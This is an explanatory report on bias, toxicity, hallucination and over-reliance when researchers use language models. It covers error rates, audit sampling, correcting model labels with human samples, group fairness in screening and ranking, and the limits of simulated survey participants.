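# Bias, toxicity, hallucination and over-reliance when language models are used in research

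## How research uses language models, and the four risks

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known examples. Researchers use them to search literature, write code, label data and transcribe interviews, and in some studies participants interact directly with a model. Such use carries four risks. A model may treat or portray groups unfairly (bias), produce abusive or dangerous content (toxicity), or present something false as fact (hallucination). Its users may also stop checking its output or directing the work (over-reliance).

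### What a language model does

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. In training, developers first adjust the model's internal numbers until these probabilities fit a huge body of existing text, then adjust the numbers further using examples of good replies and ratings of replies. The model does not look up facts unless someone has connected it to a search engine or a set of documents.

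The same prompt can give different outputs because the program usually draws the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. Suppose a model that labels survey comments gives "agree" a probability of 0.7 and "disagree" 0.3. About three of every ten runs on the same comment will give "disagree". Many systems have a temperature setting that controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation, though small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change the output when the top tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

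*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lists this randomness among the common sources of false output. Randomness also makes results harder to reproduce. So does change over time, because providers update and withdraw models, and the same prompt may produce different output six months later. *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) points to both problems in its review of earlier work. Readers therefore need the exact model version, dates, prompts and settings to repeat the work, and a methods section that names only "ChatGPT" is not enough.

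### Protocols and ethics committees

A protocol is the written plan of a study, which researchers submit for review before the study starts. It sets out the research question, who will take part, what will happen to them, what data the team will collect and what the team will do if something goes wrong. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews research with human participants and can approve a protocol, ask for changes or refuse it. Much in the US system depends on whether a study exceeds minimal risk, meaning harm or discomfort no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations.

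Reviewers can only assess a language model if the protocol mentions it. Researchers now use these models so often that leaving them out of a protocol is only weak evidence that the study won't use one.

### How many researchers use language models, and for what

Estimates of how many scientists use AI vary widely depending on who answers the survey. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that nearly half of the scientists they surveyed use some form of AI every day. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that only about 7% of that sample of 637 use it rarely or never, but adds that recruitment through online panels may have favoured frequent users. In a Nature poll of scientists, 34% said they never use AI tools. Even by that estimate, about two thirds of scientists use AI at least occasionally, though "AI" in these surveys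 includes more than language models.

*Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 58% of researchers in a 2025 global survey used AI, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% felt adequately trained.

Researchers seem to be using language models for work that affects their results more directly. In 2024, 81% of the 816 published authors who responded to a survey by Liao and colleagues had used a language model in their research. They reported seeking information and editing most often, and analysing or generating data least often. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) covers 1,260 quantitative social scientists. By early 2026, their most common use was writing code to analyse data, and only about a third of those who used AI had let it draft prose. One in five regularly used a coding agent, a program that writes and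 runs analysis code on its own, with rates from 39% among economists to 4% in education. Unlike clumsy prose, an error in analysis code can change a finding. The size of the shift is uncertain because the two samples are not comparable and Anthropic recruited participants by offering access to its own product.

In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT research plan. Reading accounted for 28% of the average scientist's research messages and writing for 27%, according to a summary in 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). *Science at the Frontier* reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. In about 23% of the messages about ideas, they asked it to propose the research question itself.

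These scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after only about a third of their requests. They may have checked other answers in ways the chat does not record, such as using a library or running the code. Checking takes time, though. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that about 45% of the 251 participants who also answered a survey said that having to check or correct answers limited the model's value. In the Google survey that Hall describes, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A busy team can recover this time by checking less, and so can begin to over-rely on the model without deciding to.

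### Five roles in a study

What can go wrong, and for whom, depends less on which model a team uses than on what the model does in the study.

In its most familiar role, the model assists the researcher. For example, *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study with eight computer scientists, used AI tools to search literature and polish prose but left all coding and interpretation of the interviews to the primary researcher. Readers of the findings are the most exposed, because they may act on a citation or number that nobody verified. Staff bear some risk too, since their names are on the paper. Participants are also exposed when a researcher pastes their words into the tool.

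Researchers can also use models as measuring instruments, to label or transcribe raw material. In the same interview study, AI produced first-pass transcripts that the researcher checked against the audio. On a much larger scale, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to decide which papers counted as AI-augmented research. A model's errors enter the dataset and every analysis built on it, and may mislead readers and people who make policy for the groups in the data. If labels also determine who enters a trial or gets a follow-up call, errors harm individual participants. The staff who supply or correct labels can also be harmed by having to read abusive posts. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *The Only Way is Ethics*, recommend that projects treat crowd workers, the people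 hired online for such tasks, as human participants, with informed consent and ethics review where possible.

A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer as a person of a given description would. A team planning a health survey might prompt a model to reply as a 70-year-old widower in a rural town, repeat this for a thousand other descriptions and tabulate the replies. Because there are no human participants, the people who could be harmed are the groups whose views the output is supposed to represent and the readers who take it for evidence about them. Neither has consented, and real widowers have no opportunity to object to the answers.

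Other studies use a participant-facing model, whose output participants see or hear directly. An example is a chatbot that interviews people about their drinking and writes its own follow-up questions. Participants are the first people at risk, and the harm can happen before anyone on the team has read the conversation. An ethics committee can approve the exact wording of a questionnaire, but not of questions the model writes during the interview. Staff who later read the transcripts may also encounter distressing material.

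Finally, the model may be the intervention under test. Anthropic's survey is the first wave of a study that includes a randomised experiment, in which researchers receive access to the coding agent Claude Code and the team measures its effect on their productivity. Participants bear the direct risks, including over-reliance on the tool. People outside the study bear some risk too, because any errors the tool introduces may end up in the papers that participants publish. The team can replace the interview chatbot with a human interviewer, but switching off a model that is the treatment ends that part of the experiment, so the team needs to state in the protocol, in advance, when that should happen.

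Many studies use language models in more than one role. A trial of a counselling chatbot might use a second model to score the conversations. The chatbot and the scoring model need separate scrutiny, even if both run on the same commercial product.

### The four risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks compiled from existing classifications, provides a common vocabulary for these risks. Slattery and colleagues began with 777 risks from 43 documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced a fourth version with more than 1,700. The current site, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, six of which cover the four risks in this report.

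| Risk | MIT subdomain | Core of the definition | Example in a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal treatment or unfair representation of groups | A simulated older woman gives only stereotyped answers |
| Bias | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Accuracy depends on group membership | A transcription tool makes more errors with one accent |
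| Toxicity | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Harmful, abusive, unsafe or inappropriate content, including advice | An interview chatbot gives a distressed participant dangerous advice |
| Hallucination | 3.1 False or misleading information | Incorrect or deceptive information, produced inadvertently | A summary reports a result that the article does not contain |
| Over-reliance: ceasing to check | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Undue trust in or dependence on an AI system | Staff accept labels without reading the excerpts |
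| Over-reliance: ceasing to direct | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People delegate key decisions to an AI system | A model's score alone decides who enters the trial |

Subdomain 3.1 is close to hallucination but wider, since Slattery and colleagues also include poorly researched and unintelligible text. They place deliberate deception by people elsewhere in the taxonomy. In research, hallucination usually means something narrower, as an example in *Ten simple rules for using large language models in science, version 1.0* shows. Smith, Bello and colleagues (2024) asked an early version of ChatGPT for an estimate of the world's plant biomass, with a reference. The figure it returned can be traced to a real paper, but it cited a different real paper that contains no such estimate. A reader who checked only that the cited paper existed would have missed the error.

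Subdomain 5.1 includes emotional dependence on AI systems and inappropriate relationships with them, as well as no longer checking their output. Dependence and inappropriate relationships matter for participants who talk to a chatbot over weeks, but hardly at all for a research assistant correcting transcripts. Applying subdomain 5.2 takes some judgement. Scientists who ask ChatGPT to propose research questions are still directing the work if they pick one on its merits, but not if they take the first suggestion just because it is there.

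Bias, toxicity and hallucination appear in the model's output, while over-reliance is a failure by the people using the model. Over-reliance makes the output problems more harmful, because an invented reference, for example, does harm only if someone fails to catch it.

The literature covers these risks unevenly. Slattery and colleagues found that 63% of the documents they reviewed discussed unfair discrimination, while 20% discussed unequal performance, 24% overreliance and 27% loss of agency. These figures show how often the documents discussed each risk, not how often the harm occurs. Still, a committee that based its checklist on general writing about AI risk could easily overlook a transcription tool that fails for some speakers, or a team that no longer reads what it approves.

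Eto's *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool*, a guide for ethics committees reviewing AI in human subjects research, uses the same three MIT domains (discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and human-computer interaction) and adds a fourth, privacy and security. Committees already review privacy in any study that collects personal data.

### Error rates

To measure how often a model is wrong, a team needs a reference standard, which is a set of answers established independently of the model, such as labels from trained coders who have not seen its output. For yes-or-no labels, the false positive rate is the share of true "no" cases that the model marks "yes", and the false negative rate is the share of true "yes" cases that it marks "no".

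Suppose a team has 10,000 interview excerpts, of which 1,000 mention self-harm, and uses a model to flag the ones that do. The model flags 900 of the 1,000 real mentions and 450 of the other 9,000 excerpts. Its false negative rate is 10% (100 of 1,000), and its false positive rate is 5% (450 of 9,000). It is right 94.5% of the time, but a model that flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time. A third of the 1,350 flagged excerpts are false alarms, because even a small error rate produces many errors when it applies to the much larger group of excerpts that don't mention self-harm.

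Which rate matters more depends on how the flags are used. If a flag triggers a call from a clinician, a missed case may lead to a death, while a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary phone call. If the flags are used only to estimate how common such mentions are, missed cases and false alarms partly cancel out, though here the estimate would still be 13.5% instead of the true 10%.

Papers often report a single figure, the F1 score. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and recall (the share of real cases found), and it runs from 0 to 1. The self-harm model would score about 0.77. The model that Hao and colleagues used scored 0.875 against expert labels, which is respectable, but readers cannot tell from the score alone whether the model mostly missed AI-augmented papers or mostly over-counted them. Missing papers would make an estimate of AI's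 spread through science too low, and over-counting them would make it too high. A protocol should therefore give both rates separately for each group that the study compares.

### The arithmetic of an audit sample

Teams rarely have a reference standard for their whole dataset, because if they had such a standard, they would not need the model. They can instead draw an audit sample, which is a random selection of outputs that people check to estimate the error rate of the rest.

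Suppose *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 300 checks find no errors, we can rule out error rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence. With 30 clean checks, we can rule out only rates above roughly 10%. The size of the whole dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The rule applies only when the checks find no errors. One error among 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

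The conclusion also depends on how the team draws the sample. Checking the first 300 outputs, or the 300 that looked odd, doesn't support it. A pooled sample also provides little information about small groups. If 30 of the 300 checked transcripts come from speakers with a particular accent and the check finds no errors, the error rate for those speakers could still be as high as about 10%.

Estimating how many cases the model missed requires a separate sample of the excerpts it did not flag. In the self-harm example, there are 8,650 of these. Even if a check of 300 had found no mentions of self-harm, 1% of the unflagged excerpts, or about 86, could still be misses. That would be nearly 9% of all real mentions, so the false negative rate can be troubling even when misses are a small share of the unflagged excerpts.

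Someone must also be able to recognise an error. Smith and colleagues point out that people can quickly verify a citation or run code, but checking a summary or a transcript takes much longer, so they are tempted to trust it. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) turned to the people best placed to judge, asking scientists to rate hypotheses that an automated system had extracted from their own papers. Only 1.4% of the scientists called the extracted hypotheses hallucinations, but this figure does not count every inaccuracy, because the scale also had a milder option that allowed for "some deviations".

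Some study designs rule out an audit. To protect the scientists' privacy, the OpenAI team sorted its half a million messages with an automatic classifier and read none of them. 许 reports that this left no way to verify the labels by hand. A committee may well accept that trade-off, but the protocol should state it.

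## Bias when a model labels, screens or ranks

### Statistical bias and unfair treatment

"Bias" covers two problems, statistical bias and unfair treatment. Statistical bias is error consistently in one direction, so a larger sample does not cancel it out. If the hostile comments a model misses outnumber the harmless ones it flags, its estimate of hostility will be too low however many comments it labels. Unfair treatment here means that errors affect one group more often than another.

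Error rates that differ between groups can create statistical bias. Suppose that 20% of online comments addressed to men and 20% of those addressed to women are hostile. A model that produces no false positives, but misses 10% of the hostile comments to men and 25% of those to women, will estimate the rates at 18% and 15%. Researchers who relied on these labels would wrongly conclude that men face more hostility.

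Errors in one direction can also harm groups unequally, even when the error rate is the same in every group. Suppose a model that flags patients for extra support misses 20% of those who need it in each group. If 30% of one group and 10% of another need support, the model will miss six in every hundred people in the first group and two in every hundred in the second.

Equal error rates do not make a comparison accurate either, because they shrink it:

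measured difference = true difference × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

If a model mislabels 15% of positives and 15% of negatives, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two groups shows up as 7. Error rates that differ between the groups can distort the estimate more, even when the model is more accurate overall. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug study in which a model reads 10,000 patients' health records for an adverse event. The drug's true effect, as a regression coefficient, was 1.0. A labeller that flipped 15% of its labels at random produced an estimate of 0.62. A second labeller was right 93.6% of the time, but it missed 25% of the real events among treated patients and only 1% among the rest. Its estimate was 0.37, which made the drug look much safer than it was. A third labeller, about as accurate as the second, missed events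 mainly in the comparison group and produced an estimate of 1.43.

### Labelling texts for analysis

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels. They counted the model-based result as wrong if it found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. They use the term "LLM hacking" for reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not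 anyone intended it.

The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the hypotheses without a real difference came out significant. Where there was a real difference, the labels hid it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Random labels would give a risk of 53%, so 31% is a poor result.

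The study probably overstates the risk with current models, since GPT-4o was among the strongest it tested. However, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) lowered the Llama models' risk by only five points. The study also treats statistical significance in the human-labelled data as the truth. When a result is close to the significance threshold, a trivial change in labels can change whether it is significant, and error rates there approached 70%. Errors were also common far from the threshold. High agreement among human coders did not predict safe use of a model.

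A team could usually get the answer it wanted by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. This is a good reason to fix the model, prompt and settings in the protocol and to report every combination tried.

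The choice of model can change a study's result even when the team is honest. Yang and Wang reanalysed a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, in which trained people had scored the pupils' essays. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44. When Yang and Wang replaced them with scores from each of eight models, the effect was still positive but always smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to 0.44, so a team can't safely choose a model on correlation alone.

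Prompt wording has a less predictable influence. Baumann and colleagues' analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, and adding examples or detail to the prompt accounted for under 1% of that explained portion. Information in the prompt about who wrote a text may matter more. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues shifted a model's annotations by 12 to 13 points. A team can prevent this error by removing names and employers before labelling.

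Training data is harder to control. A model learns what counts as "angry" or "professional" from other people's texts and ratings, and it reproduces their biases. Toxicity classifiers that penalise dialects are a well-known example (see "Toxic and dangerous output").

### Correcting the labels with a human sample

Teams can correct a model-based estimate by having people label a random subset. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning both rest on a formula that Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, set out for regression:

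corrected value = *g* + (*S*/*π*)(*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the model's label for a text, *Y* is the human label, *S* is 1 if a person labelled that text and 0 if not, and *π* is the probability that the text entered the human sample. Texts outside the sample keep the model's label. For texts in the sample, the difference between the human and model labels is weighted by 1/*π* to account for the texts that nobody checked. On average, the result equals what people would have found if they had labelled every text.

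In the hostile-comment example, the model labeled 18% of comments to men and 15% of comments to women as hostile. The team draws 200 comments at random from each group for people to label. In a typical sample, people's rate is 2 points higher than the model's on the same comments for men, and 5 points higher for women. Adding these corrections to the model's original rates gives 20% for both groups. If the full dataset is large, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about ±3.6 points. The model's labels still help, because the same 400 human labels alone would give about ±7.8 points.

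Design-based supervised learning adds a step by first training a small second model on the human sample to predict the human label from the language model's output and other variables. It then corrects that prediction in the same way. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates software for both methods, the packages ppi_py and dsl.

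Correcting the models' labels brings modest gains on real data. Wang and Li tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. When given the models' probabilities instead of only their top label, design-based supervised learning cut the error in the regression coefficients by 8% to 21% compared with human labels alone. The simpler correction did worse than human labels alone for two of the three models on hate speech. On the protest data, the errors were smallest without correction, presumably because the models' labels were already good. A team cannot know whether its models' labels are good enough to use uncorrected until people have labelled a sample.

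Baumann and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their tests, 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, while mixing human and model labels without correction gave 30% to 38%. Correction also reduced false positives, but it missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than uncorrected mixing did. Even 1,000 human labels with no model left an overall risk of about 20%. Baumann and colleagues counted flipped significance tests, whereas Wang and Li measured the size of the error. In both studies, though, much of the protection against error comes from the human labels, and a protocol that doesn't include any lacks that protection.

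Correction also has limits that better models won't remove. As with an audit sample, the team must choose the texts for human labelling at random, with known probabilities and enough texts from each small group. The method treats the human labels as the truth, so if the coders share a prejudice, correction moves the estimate towards it. The method also corrects only averages. It can't identify which of the unchecked labels are wrong, which matters a great deal when each label decides something about a person.

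### Screening people for eligibility

When a model screens people, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of eligible people it rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ineligible people it accepts. The team needs both for each group. The gaps between groups A and B are:

false negative gap = FNR(B) − FNR(A)

false positive gap = FPR(B) − FPR(A)

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients who are eligible for a trial, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The screening tool misses 10% of the eligible people in A and 25% of those in B, a gap of 15 percentage points in the false negative rate. It finds 720 people from A and 150 from B. If everyone it finds enrols, B makes up 17.2% of the sample instead of 20%. The pooled miss rate is 13%, close enough to A's 10% that a reader would not suspect a problem.

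| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Missed | 80 (10%) | 50 (25%) | 130 (13%) |
| Enrolled | 720 | 150 | 870 |
| Share of eligible people | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of enrolled sample | 82.8% | 17.2% | 100% |

The trial's main result may barely change. If the treatment lowers a symptom score by 10 points in A and 4 points in B, the average effect rises from 8.8 to about 9.0. The result for group B is affected more, because losing a quarter of its participants widens its margin of error by about 15%. If the tool tends to miss the sicker people in B, or those with the shortest records, the remaining 150 will also be unrepresentative of group B. The 50 people missed in B also lose the chance to take part and never learn that they were eligible.

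A team can find this gap only by reading the records of people the tool rejected. If one patient in five is eligible, 500 random records from each group will include about 100 eligible people. The estimated gap of 15 points would then have a margin of error of about 10 points, so a sample of this size is barely large enough to show that the gap is real.

Differences in how a model treats groups can come from the records, the prompt or the model itself. People who have had less medical care have less complete records, so a model told to reject anyone with a missing test result will reject more of them. Models also differ in their biases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese models on the same clinical tasks and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication, while Baichuan was more likely than the other two to under-represent ethnic minorities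 in the cases it wrote.

A tool whose error rates differ between groups may still be fairer than the procedure it replaces. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) notes that cancer trials often under-represent minorities, elderly people and rural groups, and that screening every patient for many trials could help. If staff only have time to read half the records, they will miss about half of the eligible people in group B, twice as many as the tool does. The committee should therefore ask for the current procedure's error rates in each group as well as the tool's.

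### Why the rates cannot all be equal

A team might promise that its tool will be equally accurate for everyone in every sense. When groups differ in how many of their members are eligible, it generally can't keep that promise. Positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision, here the share of accepted people who really are eligible. If *p* is the share of the group that is eligible, then:

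PPV = *p*(1 − FNR) ÷ [*p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR]

Suppose a tool has the same error rates in two groups, with 10% false negatives and 5% false positives. If 20% of the first group is eligible, 82% of the people the tool accepts from that group are eligible. If only 5% of the second group is eligible, the figure drops to 49%, because the tool has fewer eligible people to accept and more ineligible people to accept by mistake.

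To raise the second group's predictive value to 82% without missing more people, the team would have to cut that group's false positive rate to about 1%, which would make the two groups' error rates unequal. A tool that accepts at least some eligible people can have equal predictive values and equal error rates only if the groups have the same share of eligible people or the tool makes no false positives.

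Researchers therefore have to state in the protocol which kind of equality matters and why. If staff check everyone the tool accepts, a false positive leads only to a phone call, so equal false negative rates should usually come first. If people go straight from the tool to a risky treatment, a low predictive value in one group endangers its members, although it is better to add a human check in that case.

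### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test asks a narrower question. The team runs the same input twice with only a group marker changed, such as a patient's stated race, and counts how often the decision changes:

counterfactual flip rate = cases in which the decision changes ÷ all cases tested

Some decisions change even when the input stays the same, because model output is partly random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen invented medical cases ten times each without changing anything. The decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs, a rate they call the instability floor. Across six models, it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

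However, a flip rate near the floor does not prove fairness. For a yes-or-no decision, the expected flip rate equals the average floor of the two versions plus δ², where δ is how much the marker changes the probability of a "yes". If a marker raises that probability from 50% to 60%, the floor averages 49% and the expected flip rate is 50%, so a ten-point difference between the versions adds only one point to the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend also counting the direction of the flips. If 40 cases change against one group and 15 change in its favour, noise is an unlikely explanation.

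Tests of medical recommendations have produced very different results. In a Nature Medicine paper featured in UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, with the clinical details held constant. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models directed cases labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. Some LGBTQIA+ groups received mental health recommendations six to seven times as often as other groups. High-income patients got more recommendations for advanced imaging. Random flips would not produce these shifts in one direction over 1.7 million outputs.

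FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 question variants built from 801 medical exam cases, compares how accurately models answer for different patient groups. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on its first version, *AMQA*, and found that GPT-4.1 was 11 to 15 percentage points more accurate for privileged groups and Qwen-Max 25 to 29 points. A later version found gaps of 3 to 19 points in twelve models. But the variants change more than the group marker. In one pair, the White patient lives in an affluent suburb and feels well informed, while the Black patient attends a community clinic and is confused about the treatment. The team also had models rewrite variants that failed to change a test model's answer. On an older dataset that swapped only the marker, GPT-4o's gap between White and Black patients was 4 points, compared with 19 using Xiao and colleagues' method. FairMedQA is useful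 for finding how badly a model can fail, but not for estimating how often it fails with ordinary patients.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found almost no such bias. They tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on cases they wrote themselves and 50 written by clinicians. The patient's race and sex varied, and were either stated directly or suggested only by name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this part of the study remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain severity ratings were close enough to rule out meaningful differences, but the opioid decisions were less certain because a smaller first study could not exclude gaps of about 20 points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than race or sex. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one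 configuration and 93% from another.

These results can all be true, because the studies used different markers, tasks and models. Young and Matthews also describe a triage audit that found harmful changes when a case mentioned homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. So a published audit of another model or of the same model doing another task is weak evidence about bias in the tool a protocol uses.

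A tool can also pass a counterfactual test and still have error rates that differ between groups. If group B's records are shorter, the tool may miss more of that group's members and still give the same answer when someone changes "B" to "A" in a record, because the record stays short. A screening study needs to compare error rates between groups as well as run a counterfactual test.

### Ranking papers, authors and applications

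Ranking can reveal preferences that don't show when a model decides one case at a time. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for a paper, a dataset or a CV. Every model approved all the requests when they came one at a time. When only one of two people could receive the material, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured requesters from the Global South, mostly those from poor countries, while two small models, Gemma and Llama, favoured the Global North. The order of the options also affected some models' choices, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. A team that plans to rank applications with a model should test it on ranking, with the order reversed as well, rather than on scoring applications one at a time.

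In peer review, models most consistently favour prestigious institutions. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, took ten papers from the journal PNAS and attached 40 invented names and four real universities to them, two famous (Harvard and Stanford) and two little known. They had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer, and collected 402,500 responses. When the same text was attributed to a less prestigious university, the editor scored it about 1.0% lower and the reviewer 0.6% lower. The reviewer also rejected 7.2% of these submissions, compared with 6.7% for the famous universities, a difference that was only just significant.

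Differences by gender and race were even smaller, with one exception that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The penalty for women relative to men in rejection recommendations was 1.6 percentage points larger at less prestigious universities than at famous ones.

These are small effects in one older, inexpensive model, and the papers were good enough to have been published already. A 1% penalty won't change the decision on a paper far above the acceptance line, but it can change the decision on one at the line, where many applications in grant and journal rankings fall. Howell and colleagues cite two other audits with similar results. One found a preference for highly ranked institutions across nine models, and the other, covering more than 1,000 economics papers, found higher ratings for elite institutions and prominent male authors. Human reviewers favour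 prestige too, and because no people reviewed the same papers, the experiment can't show whether the model is more biased than they are.

Training data is a likely source of this bias. When Howell and colleagues asked a related model to invent CVs for the same names and universities, it gave tenure much more often to people at famous universities, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. It also gave tenure to 31% of the women and 55% of the men, while the real figures were 41% and 54%. Models also favour famous names when they invent references, as discussed in "Fabricated references, transcripts, summaries and answers".

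Removing names and affiliations before the model sees the text reduces bias more dependably than telling the model to be fair. Studies cited by Howell and colleagues found that such instructions often reduce bias only superficially. But even after the team had removed the names, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, probably because its training data included preprints or press coverage. The model stopped recognising the papers only after the team reworded their titles and abstracts.

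### What a reviewer should request

When a model labels data, a reviewer should ask for its false positive and false negative rates in each group, measured against human labels on a random sample. The protocol should fix the model version and prompt in advance, name the correction method and include a second model as a check. When a model screens people, the reviewer needs the same rates for each group and the number of people behind them, including people the tool rejected. The reviewer also needs a counterfactual test of the exact configuration the team will use, showing how often decisions flip even when the person's group is unchanged, and which groups gain or lose when it is changed. When a model ranks applications, the team should show what information it removes from them and whether reversing their order changes the result.

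Committees have stronger grounds to ask for this evidence when a model's errors affect participants. Under US rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, a restriction that Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb discuss critically in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*. A biased screening tool harms people during the study, so the restriction does not apply to that harm.

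| Vague answer | Problem | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is 95% accurate." | The average can hide a high error rate in one group | Both error rates for each group, with sample sizes |
| "We instruct the model to ignore race and gender." | The instruction may fail, and records contain other clues | A counterfactual test with the final prompt, plus error rates by group |
| "A clinician reviews all matches." | Nobody sees the eligible people whom the tool rejected | A random sample of rejected records from each group |
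| "We will monitor for bias." | There is no measure, date or consequence | A named measure, a schedule and a limit that triggers action |

A specific answer for the hospital trial above might read: "Before recruitment, two clinicians who cannot see the tool's decisions will review 500 random records from each group. If the tool misses at least 10 percentage points more eligible people in one group than in the other, staff will screen that group by hand until a new sample shows a smaller gap."

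## Bias when a model stands in for people

A counterfactual test can show whether a screening tool gives the same answer when only a patient's race changes, as it should. A simulated participant, however, should often answer differently when the description in the prompt changes, because the description is there to change the answer. To find out whether its answers differ in the way real people's do, a team has to compare the two.

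### Making a simulated participant

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* and called it "silicon sampling". They gave GPT-3, an early language model, descriptions of real respondents to the American National Election Study (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, and had it answer as those people. The simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a review of the field. *AI-generated survey data*, an online summary of the evidence, reports that these figures are for presidential vote choice in three election years and that the associations between variables were also close to the real ones. However, vote choice is an easy test because an American's party affiliation nearly determines it.

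The method has four steps, and distortion can enter at each of them.

1. The team writes a description of each person, such as "a 52-year-old divorced Hispanic woman with some college education who earns $50,000 a year". It contains only the traits that the team thought to include.
2. A program puts the description and the survey question into a prompt and instructs the model to answer as that person. The model relies on whatever its training text associates with such a description, including what other people have written about the group.
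3. The model produces an answer, often several times for each description. Repeated answers differ only through the random draw of tokens, whereas real people who fit the same description differ because they have led different lives.
4. The team analyses the answers as if each came from a separate person, although they may all share the same mistake.

### Groups as outsiders see them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether models portray a group as its members do or as outsiders imagine it. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and compared their written answers with those of four models, including GPT-4, for 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated members of a group they did not belong to. For each identity, they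 collected 100 answers from each source and used six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons per question across the four models.

One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the models resembled outsiders in more than half of the 48 comparisons for each of four groups (non-binary people, people with impaired vision, Generation Z and women), but in only 15 for White people. The effect did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive, where identity made little difference to the answers.

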